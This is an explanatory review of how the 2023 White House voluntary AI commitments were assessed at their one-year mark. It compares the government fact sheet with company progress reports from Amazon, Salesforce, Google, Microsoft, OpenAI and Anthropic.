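# One-Year Reviews of the 2023 White House AI Commitments

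## What had the companies promised, and who checked after a year?

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises about safety, security and public trust that AI companies made to US President Joe Biden's administration. Seven companies made them on 21 July 2023, and nine more followed over the next twelve months. The promises concern generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or other content on request. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Around the first anniversary, in the summer of 2024, officials, journalists, senators and some of the companies reported or asked how the promises had been kept.

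### The eight commitments

The White House put the first two commitments under the heading of safety, the next two under security and the last four under trust. In that order, and in plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Test new models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make an AI system fail or do harm so that its developers can fix the flaws.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
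3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reports within a scope the company sets.
5. Give users a way to tell whether a sound or picture came from AI, for instance through a watermark, a hidden signal that software can recognise later.
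6. Report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them and which do not.
7. Give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Each of these headlines is followed by a paragraph or two of detail, some more specific than others. Commitment 1 lists subjects that testers must give "significant attention": biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do when it has tools or controls physical equipment; whether it can copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. Companies also promised to bring in independent experts. Commitment 3 is nearly as specific. It limits access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, and it calls for secure storage and a programme to detect insider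 threats, meaning employees or others with access who might steal or leak the weights.

A company could meet part of commitment 2 by setting up or joining a forum for shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Under commitment 4, a company could start a new bounty, contest or prize, or add its AI systems to a bug bounty it already ran.

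Commitment 5 covers only audio and visual content. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it omits text, although the White House's announcement referred broadly to users knowing when "content" is AI-generated. A chatbot's essay therefore needs no label. The companies also excluded material that people can readily tell from reality or recognise as a company's AI, such as an AI assistant's default voice. For the rest, they could use a watermark, a record of the file's origin (its "provenance"), or both, and they promised tools that would let people check whether a given item came from their systems.

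In commitment 6, companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within the commitments' scope. The report should cover the safety tests the company ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attempts to break it. Much of this usually appears in a model card, a public document describing a model's abilities, limits, tests and intended uses. Salesforce, a business software company that made the commitments in September 2023, likens model cards to nutrition labels.

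The last two commitments are the loosest. In commitment 7, the companies "commit generally" to steps such as empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse and harm) and protecting children. In commitment 8, they also agree to support efforts to train students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology.

### Three waves of signatories

The seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four were large, established technology companies. Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI were younger companies whose main business was AI.

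On 12 September 2023, eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". This group was more mixed. Nvidia is best known for chips and Scale AI for labelled training data, and several others mainly sell software to businesses. Apple alone made up the third wave, in July 2024.

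The mix of companies matters when comparing them, because all of them made commitments under the same eight headings, whatever their business. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first systematic scoring of all 16 signatories, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed that a promise to guard model weights is a poor fit for a company that largely does not develop models. Elon Musk's company xAI never signed, and FedScoop, in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, could not establish whether the White House had asked it to.

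### Which models the promises covered

Under a scope clause at the start of the July 2023 text, any of the eight commitments that mentions particular models applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

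The commitments on red-teaming, model weights, outside reporting of flaws, AI-generated content and public reports refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". These five also contain the most concrete duties of the eight. The other three, on information sharing, societal research and great challenges, have no such wording, so the scope clause does little to limit them.

On a strict reading, the main safety promises did not cover the chatbots that people were using in the summer of 2023. In 2024, a company in the first wave could also have released a small, cheap model weaker than GPT-4 with no red-teaming and still kept its word. Even for stronger models, it is hard to tell which ones were covered, because the White House gave no test for "overall more powerful" and a new model may beat GPT-4 at programming but trail it elsewhere. The word "current" is also ambiguous. It most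 naturally means the frontier of July 2023, as the examples suggest. If the bar instead rose with each stronger release, the promises would cover only models that beat every rival on the day they came out.

Officials changed the clause for the second wave. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the threshold is the most advanced model that each company had itself produced. This was more demanding for a company well behind GPT-4, because its next flagship model would be in scope even if it was far from the industry's best. Other edits softened the text. Red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and officials added a proviso about privacy law, regulation and contracts to the passages on testing and information sharing. In a new sentence in the preamble, they also recognised that companies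 have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI.

The companies in the first two waves made promises under the same headings, but the contents differed somewhat. Few outsiders could have said with confidence which models each set of promises covered. Wang and colleagues therefore judged each company on its flagship model, while acknowledging that other models might also be in scope.

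### Judging promises that came without a yardstick

Neither text sets a deadline for a company to have a bounty running or its weights secured. The companies said they were making the commitments immediately, and the commitments were to lapse once regulation replaced them.

The texts also call for "robust" red-teaming and an "appropriately secure environment" without giving criteria for judging either. As Ee and O'Brien noted, the texts don't specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore keep its promise to test a model and still release it with a serious flaw that the testing had found.

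Commitment 6 requires companies to publish reports on important new models, and commitment 1 requires them to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in those reports. But no company promised to report to anyone, including the government, on whether it was keeping the eight commitments as a whole, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues later found that nobody, including the White House, had created a mechanism to monitor the companies or keep the public informed.

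The promises still had some value. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from the law firm DWT, said they provided "some measure of accountability" while the government slowly worked on binding rules. Journalists and legislators can question a company about a public promise, and a few of the promises are easy to check in part, such as whether a company has a bug bounty that covers its AI systems.

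Most of the other commitments are hard to check, first because a company may publish nothing about them. A company that has published nothing about how it guards its model weights may be neglecting them, or it may be guarding them well and keeping quiet for good security reasons. Wang and colleagues pointed out that, outside commitment 6, the companies had mostly not promised to publish the evidence, so a lack of evidence cannot by itself prove a broken promise.

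Reviewers also have to set their own standard, and careful reviewers set different ones. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of them separately answered each question for all 16 companies. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters, even though they had worked out criteria together along the way. The team traced much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to uncertainty about how it applied to each company. Journalists or senators with less time and no agreed criteria are unlikely to be more consistent.

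Companies were already red-teaming models and paying for bug reports before July 2023, and FedScoop noted that many of the commitments covered work the firms would probably have done anyway. A list of a company's safety work in the year after it signed is therefore weak evidence that signing changed anything.

Several of the commitments are promises to "work toward", "invest in" or "prioritize" something. Almost any activity in the right area satisfies them, so a company can report its compliance as a list of activities. Such a list might show that a company held ten red-teaming exercises without showing whether the model gave dangerous help less often afterward. The companies had promised a good deal of evidence of activity but very little evidence that it reduced risk, so a reviewer in 2024 who wanted to know whether the public was safer had to look for evidence that nobody had promised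 to provide.

Biden did give federal agencies deadlines for a long series of AI tasks in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says the order "built on the voluntary commitments". Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' promises.

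### The reviews of 2024

There was no official reviewer or due date, so the people who looked back after a year chose their own questions and evidence. Their documents appeared over about eleven weeks.

- **10 July 2024.** Vasi Philomin, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business AWS, wrote Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), a company blog post.
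- **11 July.** The Washington AI Network, which brings together people from government and the AI industry, held an anniversary event in Washington. The Washington AI Network (2024) published its own account a week later.
- **22 July.** Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at the magazine MIT Technology Review, published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a news feature that draws on the companies' own answers.
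- **22 July.** Five members of the US Senate, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, sent a letter of twelve numbered questions to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.
- **26 July.** The White House issued a fact sheet, a government press document.
- **By 27 July.** Amazon published a second post, an undated opinion piece on its corporate site. The trade news site Fibre2Fashion, in *Amazon leads in responsible AI to boost US economic prosperity* (2024), carried it on 27 July.
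- **30 July.** Lynette Bye wrote *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a piece of journalism for Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy.
- **23 September.** Salesforce released a white paper on its own work, which it announced in a company post, *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024).

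## What did the White House report at the one-year mark?

The White House published its fact sheet on 26 July 2024, five days after the first anniversary of the commitments. The date came from the schedule of Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed 270 days earlier and which made that day the deadline for a batch of tasks. The fact sheet mostly lists what agencies had done under the order, and it does not assess any signatory.

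Only two sentences, both near the top, concern the commitments. The White House noted in one that the order built on promises from 15 companies, and announced in the other that Apple had also signed, "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The nineteen numbered items that follow describe the government's own work on safety, hiring, research and diplomacy. They do not cover what the companies had done, such as whether Google had red-teamed a model or Meta had opened a bug bounty.

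The White House did not write the sheet as an audit, so it would be unfair to judge it as one. Its first sentence is about the order, and The Washington Times (2024) described the announcement as part of a progress report on the federal government's efforts to carry the order out. The White House had marked the order's 90-day deadlines in the same way six months earlier, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Still, officials opened this sheet with Apple's signature and called the commitments cornerstones. Some account of how the first 15 companies had done would have supported that claim, but the administration does not appear to have published one anywhere else.

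### The agencies' work

According to the White House, agencies had completed all of the 270-day tasks on schedule, as they had every earlier one. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reported that some of the finished work was not public, so outsiders could check only part of this claim. A council of federal data officials had supposedly completed guidance on the security risks of releasing government data for AI training, but FedScoop could find no public copy. Some tasks counted as completed once one part of the government had given a document to another. A memo on AI in national security had gone to the president, and a report on models with openly available weights had gone to the White House, with publication due the following week. Both were later published, and the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's own first anniversary in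 October, lists them.

Several of the tasks dealt with the same risks as the commitments. The closest match was a set of draft guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that people could turn to good or harmful ends. The draft came from the US AI Safety Institute, a body the administration had set up inside the Department of Commerce. In its press release that day, the Department of Commerce said the draft offered seven approaches to keeping models from helping with harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. As FedScoop summarised the aims, developers should:

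- anticipate how people might misuse a model;
- manage the risk that someone steals it;
- make sure the risk of misuse is under control before they deploy it;
- collect information about misuse afterwards, and be open about the risks.

Much of this overlaps with commitments 1, 3 and 6. The draft went further in its third aim, which would close the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found between testing a model and deciding whether to release it. But the guidelines were voluntary, like the commitments, and took a long time to settle. A second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* from NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the institute.

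Commerce also released Dioptra, a free software package that measures how far different kinds of attack degrade an AI system's performance. The department suggested that government agencies and smaller businesses could use it to assess developers' claims about their own systems. A final guide to generative AI, released the same day, covers 12 risks and just over 200 actions developers can take against them. NIST sent the White House a report on tools for reducing the risks of AI-generated content, the subject of commitment 5. The Department of Energy expanded the facilities where it tests models for dangers to critical infrastructure and national security.

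The government did real work, and some of it could have made later reviews of the companies easier. But an agency's recommendation of 200 actions does not show that any company took any of them.

### Apple's signature and the officials' remarks

Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, discussed Apple's decision to sign the commitments in an interview for Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant*. Apple had presented its main AI products in June 2024, and Buchanan called the signature "a natural outgrowth" of that launch. He said it also showed that the commitments had become "the cornerstone of responsible AI innovation", which is close to the fact sheet's wording.

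Apple's decision to sign is fair evidence that large technology companies found the promises acceptable. It doesn't show much about whether the earlier signatories were keeping them, since a company may join a popular pledge because joining requires little. Apple had no year as a signatory to review, and Wang and colleagues gave it its first score later.

Buchanan also told Tech Brew, "We've done 100% of deliverables on schedule," referring to the tasks that the order had given to federal agencies, not to the companies' work.

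In Heikkilä's feature for MIT Technology Review, published four days before the fact sheet, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson thanked leading companies for their progress on their commitments. This was the nearest thing to an official verdict on the companies. It implies that the White House saw progress, but it is too general to test because a reader cannot tell which companies or commitments Patterson meant.

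Buchanan was more definite about what should come next. Buchanan said there were things the administration could not do with executive authority, and "We will need Congress to act." Biden had met in the Oval Office with senators who worked on AI the day after signing the order, but no law had followed, and Buchanan was unsure how much would happen in an election year. Republicans had also promised to repeal the order if Trump won. The White House had presented the commitments as a bridge to government action, but a year later it could not say when Congress would pass a law.

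### The promise to use "every lever"

Officials had sounded firmer in July 2023. Jeff Zients, then Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but that it also needed legislation. "The key here is implementation and execution," he said in the interview, which appears in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*. NPR's reporter, Deepa Shivaram, noted that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to account.

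Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) also reported that day that the White House could give no timeline for companies to report on themselves or for outsiders to check them. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* covered a press call on which an official said the commitments would, in some cases, change what the companies were already doing. A year later, the White House could have supported that claim by naming one practice that one company had changed, but the fact sheet contains no such example.

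Zients did not list the levers, but a few existed. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies for deceiving the public, and it might have had a case against a company that advertised a safety promise while ignoring it. The government could also set conditions on the AI it bought. In a paper setting out its own commitments, Microsoft (2023) suggested that federal agencies buying AI for critical decisions deal only with suppliers that attested to following NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Neither lever appears in the July 2024 sheet as a way of enforcing the commitments.

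The administration did use a strong legal power, the Defense Production Act, to enforce the reporting rules in the executive order. The act lets a president direct private industry for the sake of national security. The administration's slogan about pulling every lever had also changed by October 2024. Zients had applied it to enforcing the companies' promises, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that Biden had told officials to "pull every lever to keep pace with rapid advancements in AI".

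This change is defensible if the commitments were a stopgap, because officials would then do better to replace them with legal duties than to police them. The order did turn parts of two commitments into duties for some developers. The defence is weaker for the promises that the order's reporting rules did not cover, such as bug bounties and public reports on new models.

### What the White House could have known

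In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, told Axios that the government was in "a bad place" because it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Over the following year, officials gained some ways to find out, even though companies were not required to report on the commitments.

The executive order's reporting requirement was the most important. *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, reproduces the list of what developers of dual-use foundation models had to disclose. The list includes the physical and digital protections around their model weights (the subject of commitment 3) and the results of relevant red-teaming (commitment 1). Raimondo said in January 2024 that Commerce was surveying companies to obtain their safety data "so we can review it", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have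 to Report Training and Safety Tests*.

According to a legal note on Mondaq (2024), the survey is dated 26 January 2024 and went to companies that officials had identified as developing such models or planning to. These companies may not have included every signatory. By October, the White House reported that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It did not publish the results or name the companies.

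So officials may well have known more about red-teaming and the security of model weights in July 2024 than they put in the fact sheet. They had good security reasons to keep some of it private. When Commerce proposed in September to make the reports quarterly, it asked for advice on how to collect and store the sensitive data, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024). Even so, stating how many developers had answered, and whether all of them had red-teamed their latest models, would have revealed little sensitive information.

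The White House could have used public evidence to check some of the promises, such as bug bounties and reports on new models. Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 signatories this way, and the White House, which had far easier access to the companies, could have attempted a similar, if rougher, review. The lack of a reporting duty partly explains its silence at the one-year mark, but the White House also seems to have chosen not to look, or not to publish what it found.

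Microsoft's July 2023 paper contained the one explicit promise to report back. Microsoft said that it, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI would update the White House at the end of 2023 on their progress towards safety standards and their plans for continuing. The four companies would work with the White House and federal agencies to find or create a forum for recommending these standards, which would cover evaluating new safety and security issues and reducing large-scale risks. The standards were to be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties".

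The update would not have covered all eight commitments or the other signatories, but it still mattered because standards of that kind would have supplied some of the criteria for judging performance that the commitments lacked. Neither the companies nor the White House appears to have published it, and the July 2024 fact sheet does not mention it. The companies may have delivered it privately, since the pledge did not require publication.

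The closest public counterpart came from the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies had founded. Its founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, named safety standards and practices as a focus for the coming year. In the forum's *Year in Review* (2023), executive director Chris Meserole wrote that the forum was still "establishing workstreams" to develop shared practices and standards. He reported an initial $10 million for a fund to support independent safety research and mentioned a first paper on red-teaming, but did not present any finished standards or refer to the pledge to the White House. The forum published briefs on early best practices for safety evaluations and on basic security on 31 July 2024, five days after the fact sheet.

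## What did the companies say about their own progress?

Amazon and Salesforce marked their first year as signatories with posts about their own work. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had published updates earlier, and Anthropic put up a tracking page in late 2024. Each company chose what to include. Readers can compare these accounts by checking which commitments each company addressed, whether it gave numbers, and whether those numbers are evidence of activity or of reduced risk.

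### Amazon's two posts

Amazon released its main update on 10 July 2024 at the AWS Summit in New York, its cloud business's annual event. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024) reported that AWS also announced a new feature at the summit for Guardrails, a product that filters the output of customers' AI systems. Philomin, who led AWS's work on generative AI, wrote the update, and much of it describes what AWS sells.

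Amazon's update opens with totals. The company had developed over 70 tools and other "offerings" for responsible AI, published or funded over 500 papers, studies and scientific blog posts, and written more than 10 AI Service Cards, its version of model cards. These totals are evidence of activity, but it isn't clear how much of it came after Amazon made the commitments, because Philomin gave the totals "to date", with no starting point, and called responsible AI a "longstanding commitment". The only figure with a start date is for training, on which staff had spent tens of thousands of hours since July 2023.

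Philomin never mentioned the White House or its commitments, but the headings follow the White House's wording closely. One refers to "collaboration among companies and governments regarding trust and safety risks", which is nearly the text of commitment 2, and others echo commitments 5 and 8. A year earlier, Amazon had told its customers about the White House commitments within about a week of signing them. Leaving out the name did no harm in itself, but it made the gaps harder to see for readers who didn't have the list of eight commitments.

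Amazon's progress update contains nothing about protecting model weights (commitment 3) or helping outsiders find and report flaws (commitment 4), though the company may have been doing both.

Philomin said that Titan Text, Amazon's own language model, had gone through "multiple iterations" of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. He did not say how many rounds there were, what the testers found or what Amazon changed afterward. He also did not mention independent experts or tests of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, both of which are in commitment 1.

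Amazon's best evidence concerns watermarks. Its Titan Image Generator put an invisible watermark on every image by default, and customers could try an early version of a tool that detects it. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to test. The default matters because people who want to pass off images as real would mostly leave an optional watermark off. But Philomin gave no test results for the claim that the watermark resists tampering, and the update covers only images, although commitment 5 also applies to audio.

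Amazon did give a figure for effectiveness, saying Guardrails could block "up to 85%" of harmful content on top of the protection already built into the models. This is a best case, and Amazon did not describe the test behind it or give a typical result. The filter helps only customers who set it up, and the figure does not show how much harmful content reached people in practice.

For commitment 2, Amazon listed organizations it had joined and $5 million in computing credits for the US AI Safety Institute. For commitment 8, it cited two customers. BrainBox AI had built a virtual assistant for managing buildings' energy use, and the drug company Gilead was using AI to plan clinical trials. Amazon gave no figure for energy saved or for trials completed sooner.

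David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, wrote the company's second post, the opinion piece that Fibre2Fashion carried later in July. This time Amazon named the White House commitments, and Zapolsky credited them with starting a "public-private consensus approach" to the dangers of AI. He repeated the totals in slightly different words. Philomin had counted 70 "internal and external offerings, tools, and mechanisms", while Zapolsky wrote that Amazon had launched 70 "capabilities and features". An internal mechanism is not obviously a feature, so it is unclear what Amazon was counting.

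Zapolsky praised the commitments but gave little evidence and less detail than Philomin. He did not discuss red-teaming, model weights or outside reports of flaws. He spent most of his essay arguing that governments can guard against risks without holding back innovation, and that they should align their rules internationally. Philomin's post, also published by Amazon, gave some evidence but did not mention the commitments.

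Zapolsky also spoke at the anniversary event on 11 July, in conversation with Tammy Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network. The network's account lists no other speaker from a signatory, although another Amazon vice-president and Scale AI's head of government relations attended. A panel followed, with Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman; Seth Center, a technology envoy at the State Department; and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which Amazon takes part. The network wrote that their discussion "underscored the significant progress" since the commitments began, but gave no examples of that progress. White House and NIST officials attended, as did reporters from the Washington Post, Politico and CNBC, but the account mentions no questions about particular promises.

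### Salesforce's eight answers

Salesforce's September 2024 post goes through the commitments in order, with a short paragraph on each that gives highlights from a longer white paper. This format is better than Amazon's because readers can compare each answer with the commitment it is meant to address. Several of the answers don't address their commitment.

Salesforce said it had run 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, and that these had led to "a 35% reduction in toxic, biased, or unsafe outputs" in one marketing feature. This is the closest any of the companies' posts came to evidence of effect, because it links testing to a change in how a product behaved. The figure is still hard to interpret because Salesforce did not name the feature, describe the test or give the starting rate. A 35% cut could mean that bad outputs fell from 20 in a hundred to 13, or from 20 in a hundred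 thousand to 13. The figure also covers only one feature, although the 21 exercises covered many models.

The 19 exercises probably varied a good deal in length and expertise, which the count does not show. In an article on ethical hacking, Salesforce said it had hired an outside vendor for its external tests, in line with the White House commitments. It also described "lightweight" internal red-teaming, in which employees reported problems they came across while trying out products.

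The match between promise and answer gets worse from there:

- **Information sharing (commitment 2).** Salesforce cited more than 20 public articles on using AI ethically, along with guides for customers. That is general advice, while the promise concerned information that is more sensitive and more useful to other developers.
- **Model weights (commitment 3).** The answer covers physical security, legal approval and the storage of API keys, the codes that let one program use another. It does not mention weights.
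- **AI-generated content (commitment 5).** Salesforce reported over 350 ethics reviews of its products, which had produced over 100 "trust patterns", or standard safeguards. It did not mention a watermark, a label or a record of origin.
- **Public reports (commitment 6).** Salesforce publishes model cards for "a number of" its predictive models, which do jobs such as forecasting. The commitments apply to generative models.

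Salesforce's answer on AI-generated content is the oddest, because the question was so concrete. The 350 reviews don't show whether its image tools marked their output. The post is a summary, so Salesforce may have done work on marking content that it left out. But the company chose these figures as the highlight of its work on that promise, and it would presumably have led with a working watermark if it had one.

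Salesforce said it had invested more than $18.9 million in its bug bounty programme, under a heading about the commitment it had made a year earlier. But the programme began in 2015, and Salesforce has since reported higher running totals. It gave a figure of more than $23 million in a report published by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as part of its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and later over $30.4 million in a post for the programme's tenth anniversary. The $18.9 million therefore looks like nine years of spending across all of Salesforce's technology, and a reader can't tell how much of it came after September 2023 or went to flaws in AI.

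For commitment 8, Salesforce cited a programme supporting nonprofits that work on climate, which fits the commitment, but also a plan to reduce the environmental impact of AI itself, which is a separate issue. It had also released AuditNLG, a free software library for checking the safety of generated text, which reasonably addresses commitment 7.

Salesforce seems to have edited the post for marketing. The press release distributed on 23 September does not mention Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The version on its website does, and it ends with a line about the "era of AI agents".

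### Earlier updates from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google reported early, in autumn 2023. Its *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* lists all eight commitments but gives only five answers, because commitments 3 and 4 share one and commitments 6, 7 and 8 share another. Nearly the same sentence about setting policies and testing products appears in the introduction to the safety commitments and in the answer to commitments 6, 7 and 8, which cover public reports, societal research and great challenges.

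Google reported that over 2,000 people had tried to break leading language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in an event sponsored by the White House. Alongside the event, Google had invited 30 expert bug hunters to test its own products. In an internal contest, hundreds of employees had held over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model. Google wrote that the contest "helped us further enhance the safety and security of the technology", but did not describe any flaw that it fixed. Google also reported that it had paid outside security researchers over $12 million in rewards, but that figure covered all its products and was for the previous year, before the commitments existed.

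Two of Google's steps were more informative than the totals, because each corresponded directly to a promise and outsiders could confirm it. Google widened its bug bounty to cover AI systems, and it released a test version of SynthID, a tool that watermarks AI-generated images and identifies them later.

Microsoft wrote *Progress with our AI commitments* in October 2023 for an AI safety summit that the British government was about to host. The post names the White House commitment that each step was meant to advance, which neither of Amazon's posts did. The clearest step was in Bing Image Creator, which had begun to disclose automatically that its pictures were AI-generated, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for attaching a record of origin to a file. Microsoft had also enlarged its red team and funded 125 research projects at 75 institutions.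 The post summarizes a longer update and does not mention bug bounties or public reports about models. Microsoft followed it with a transparency report in May 2024.

OpenAI's update, dated 21 May 2024, was also written for a summit, this time in Seoul. OpenAI (2024) described ten safety practices and referred once to its "voluntary commitments" without naming the White House. Its main figure was that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of its new model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also said it would not release a model whose risk score was above "Medium" until safeguards had brought the score back down. OpenAI wrote the scale and did the scoring, so it controls how strict this rule is, but the rule does connect testing to a decision, which the White House text did not.

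OpenAI also claimed that its models had become "significantly safer over time", but it gave no measurement to show this. The company acknowledged that it needed better security to withstand attacks by capable states, and more time for safety testing before major launches. Such admissions are more informative than another total, but they are rare in the companies' updates.

The table sets the six documents side by side. "Addressed" means only that a company wrote something relevant.

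| Document | Commitments addressed | What the numbers count | Nearest thing to evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, autumn 2023 | All eight, in five answers | Testers, test conversations, bug rewards | None |
| Microsoft, October 2023 | 1, 2, 5 and 7; security in general for 3 | Research projects | None |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | 1 to 5, and 7 | Outside testers | "Significantly safer" models, with no figure |
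| Amazon, Philomin, July 2024 | 1, 2, and 5 to 8 | Tools, papers, service cards, training hours | A filter that blocks "up to 85%" of harmful content |
| Amazon, Zapolsky, July 2024 | 2, and 5 to 8 | The same totals | None |
| Salesforce, September 2024 | All eight by heading | Exercises, articles, reviews, bounty spending | 35% fewer bad outputs in one feature |

### What companies wrote when someone asked

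In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for statements on their progress. It invited them to go through the commitments by number and told each company what public material it had already found. It had found none for Inflection and Palantir. The Brennan Center (2025) published the replies it received.

The companies' replies to the center date from January 2025, after the one-year anniversary, but they fill some of the gaps. Google, Inflection, OpenAI and Palantir addressed all eight commitments in order. Amazon and Stability AI replied more loosely. Microsoft wrote only about a separate accord on deceptive AI content in elections, though the center had also asked about the White House commitments.

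Amazon now said it encouraged "reputable researchers" to report security weaknesses, including in its AI. It also described tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Philomin had not mentioned. It explained how it encrypted customers' data but again did not discuss the security of its own model weights.

The other replies on model weights differ widely. Inflection gave the most detail, saying that it encrypted its weights in storage and in transit and that staff who could handle them went through additional background checks. OpenAI cited "significant resources" and a general description it had published of its research supercomputers' security. Google cited its security framework and an industry coalition on secure AI that it had helped launch in July 2024. Palantir said it had little to protect because building foundation models was not a core part of its business.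 None of these companies gave the result of an outside test, so readers have to take even Inflection's details on trust.

Inflection also disclosed, perhaps unintentionally, what it hadn't done. Eighteen months after promising to bring in independent experts to test its models, it was still "exploring ways" to do so. It had no formal watermarking system. It wrote that it planned to publish the regular reports on its models that it had promised in July 2023. On the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, it described how it would evaluate a project but didn't name one.

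Stability AI, which makes image generators, said it hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024 and set up an internal red-teaming programme that June. It had made the commitments in September 2023, so they may have contributed to both steps. The dates also suggest that it had no internal red-teaming programme for about nine months after promising robust red-teaming, effective immediately. Stability AI attached C2PA records to images and video made through its online service, but did not mention images made by people who run its models on their own machines.

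Other companies listed work that predated the commitments. Palantir's bug bounty dated from 2019, and OpenAI cited a grant programme on democratic input to AI that it had announced in May 2023. OpenAI's reply also shows how broadly companies could interpret the looser commitments. It listed its reports on covert influence campaigns it had disrupted as work on society's greatest challenges, and a telephone number for reaching ChatGPT as a way of helping citizens understand AI.

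Palantir attached a paper on testing AI systems that includes a good example of how to measure a tool's effects. The paper describes a tool to help hospital nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift, using a language model to condense each medical record into a timeline. Palantir proposed to track nursing errors, time saved and patients' well-being. These are the right measures because they would show whether the tool made anyone better or worse off. Palantir was still developing the tool and reported no results.

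### Anthropic's tracking page

Anthropic listed its commitments on a page that it could keep updating. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 promises on it, which the company had made to various governments and groups over 16 months. In the version dated 19 November 2024, Anthropic (2024) sorted them into eight sets, with the 2023 White House commitments fourth. The date is only approximate, since the text also mentions a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025.

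Anthropic arranged the page by topic and ended most sections with a line naming the related pledges, but none of those lines names the 2023 White House commitments. For example, the section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" uses the White House's phrase for commitment 3, but the company linked it only to a G7 code of conduct. Readers checking the eight White House commitments had to work out which sections applied.

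Anthropic required two people to authorise access to its models, ran two private bug bounties (one for model safety, one for ordinary security flaws) and published a model card or an addendum with each new model. Its chatbot, Claude, produced only text, so commitment 5 barely applied. Anthropic's page has few numbers. The most striking concern a customer, BrainBox AI, whose technology Anthropic said had cut buildings' energy costs by up to 25% and their greenhouse gas emissions by up to 40%. Amazon had also cited BrainBox AI in its own update.

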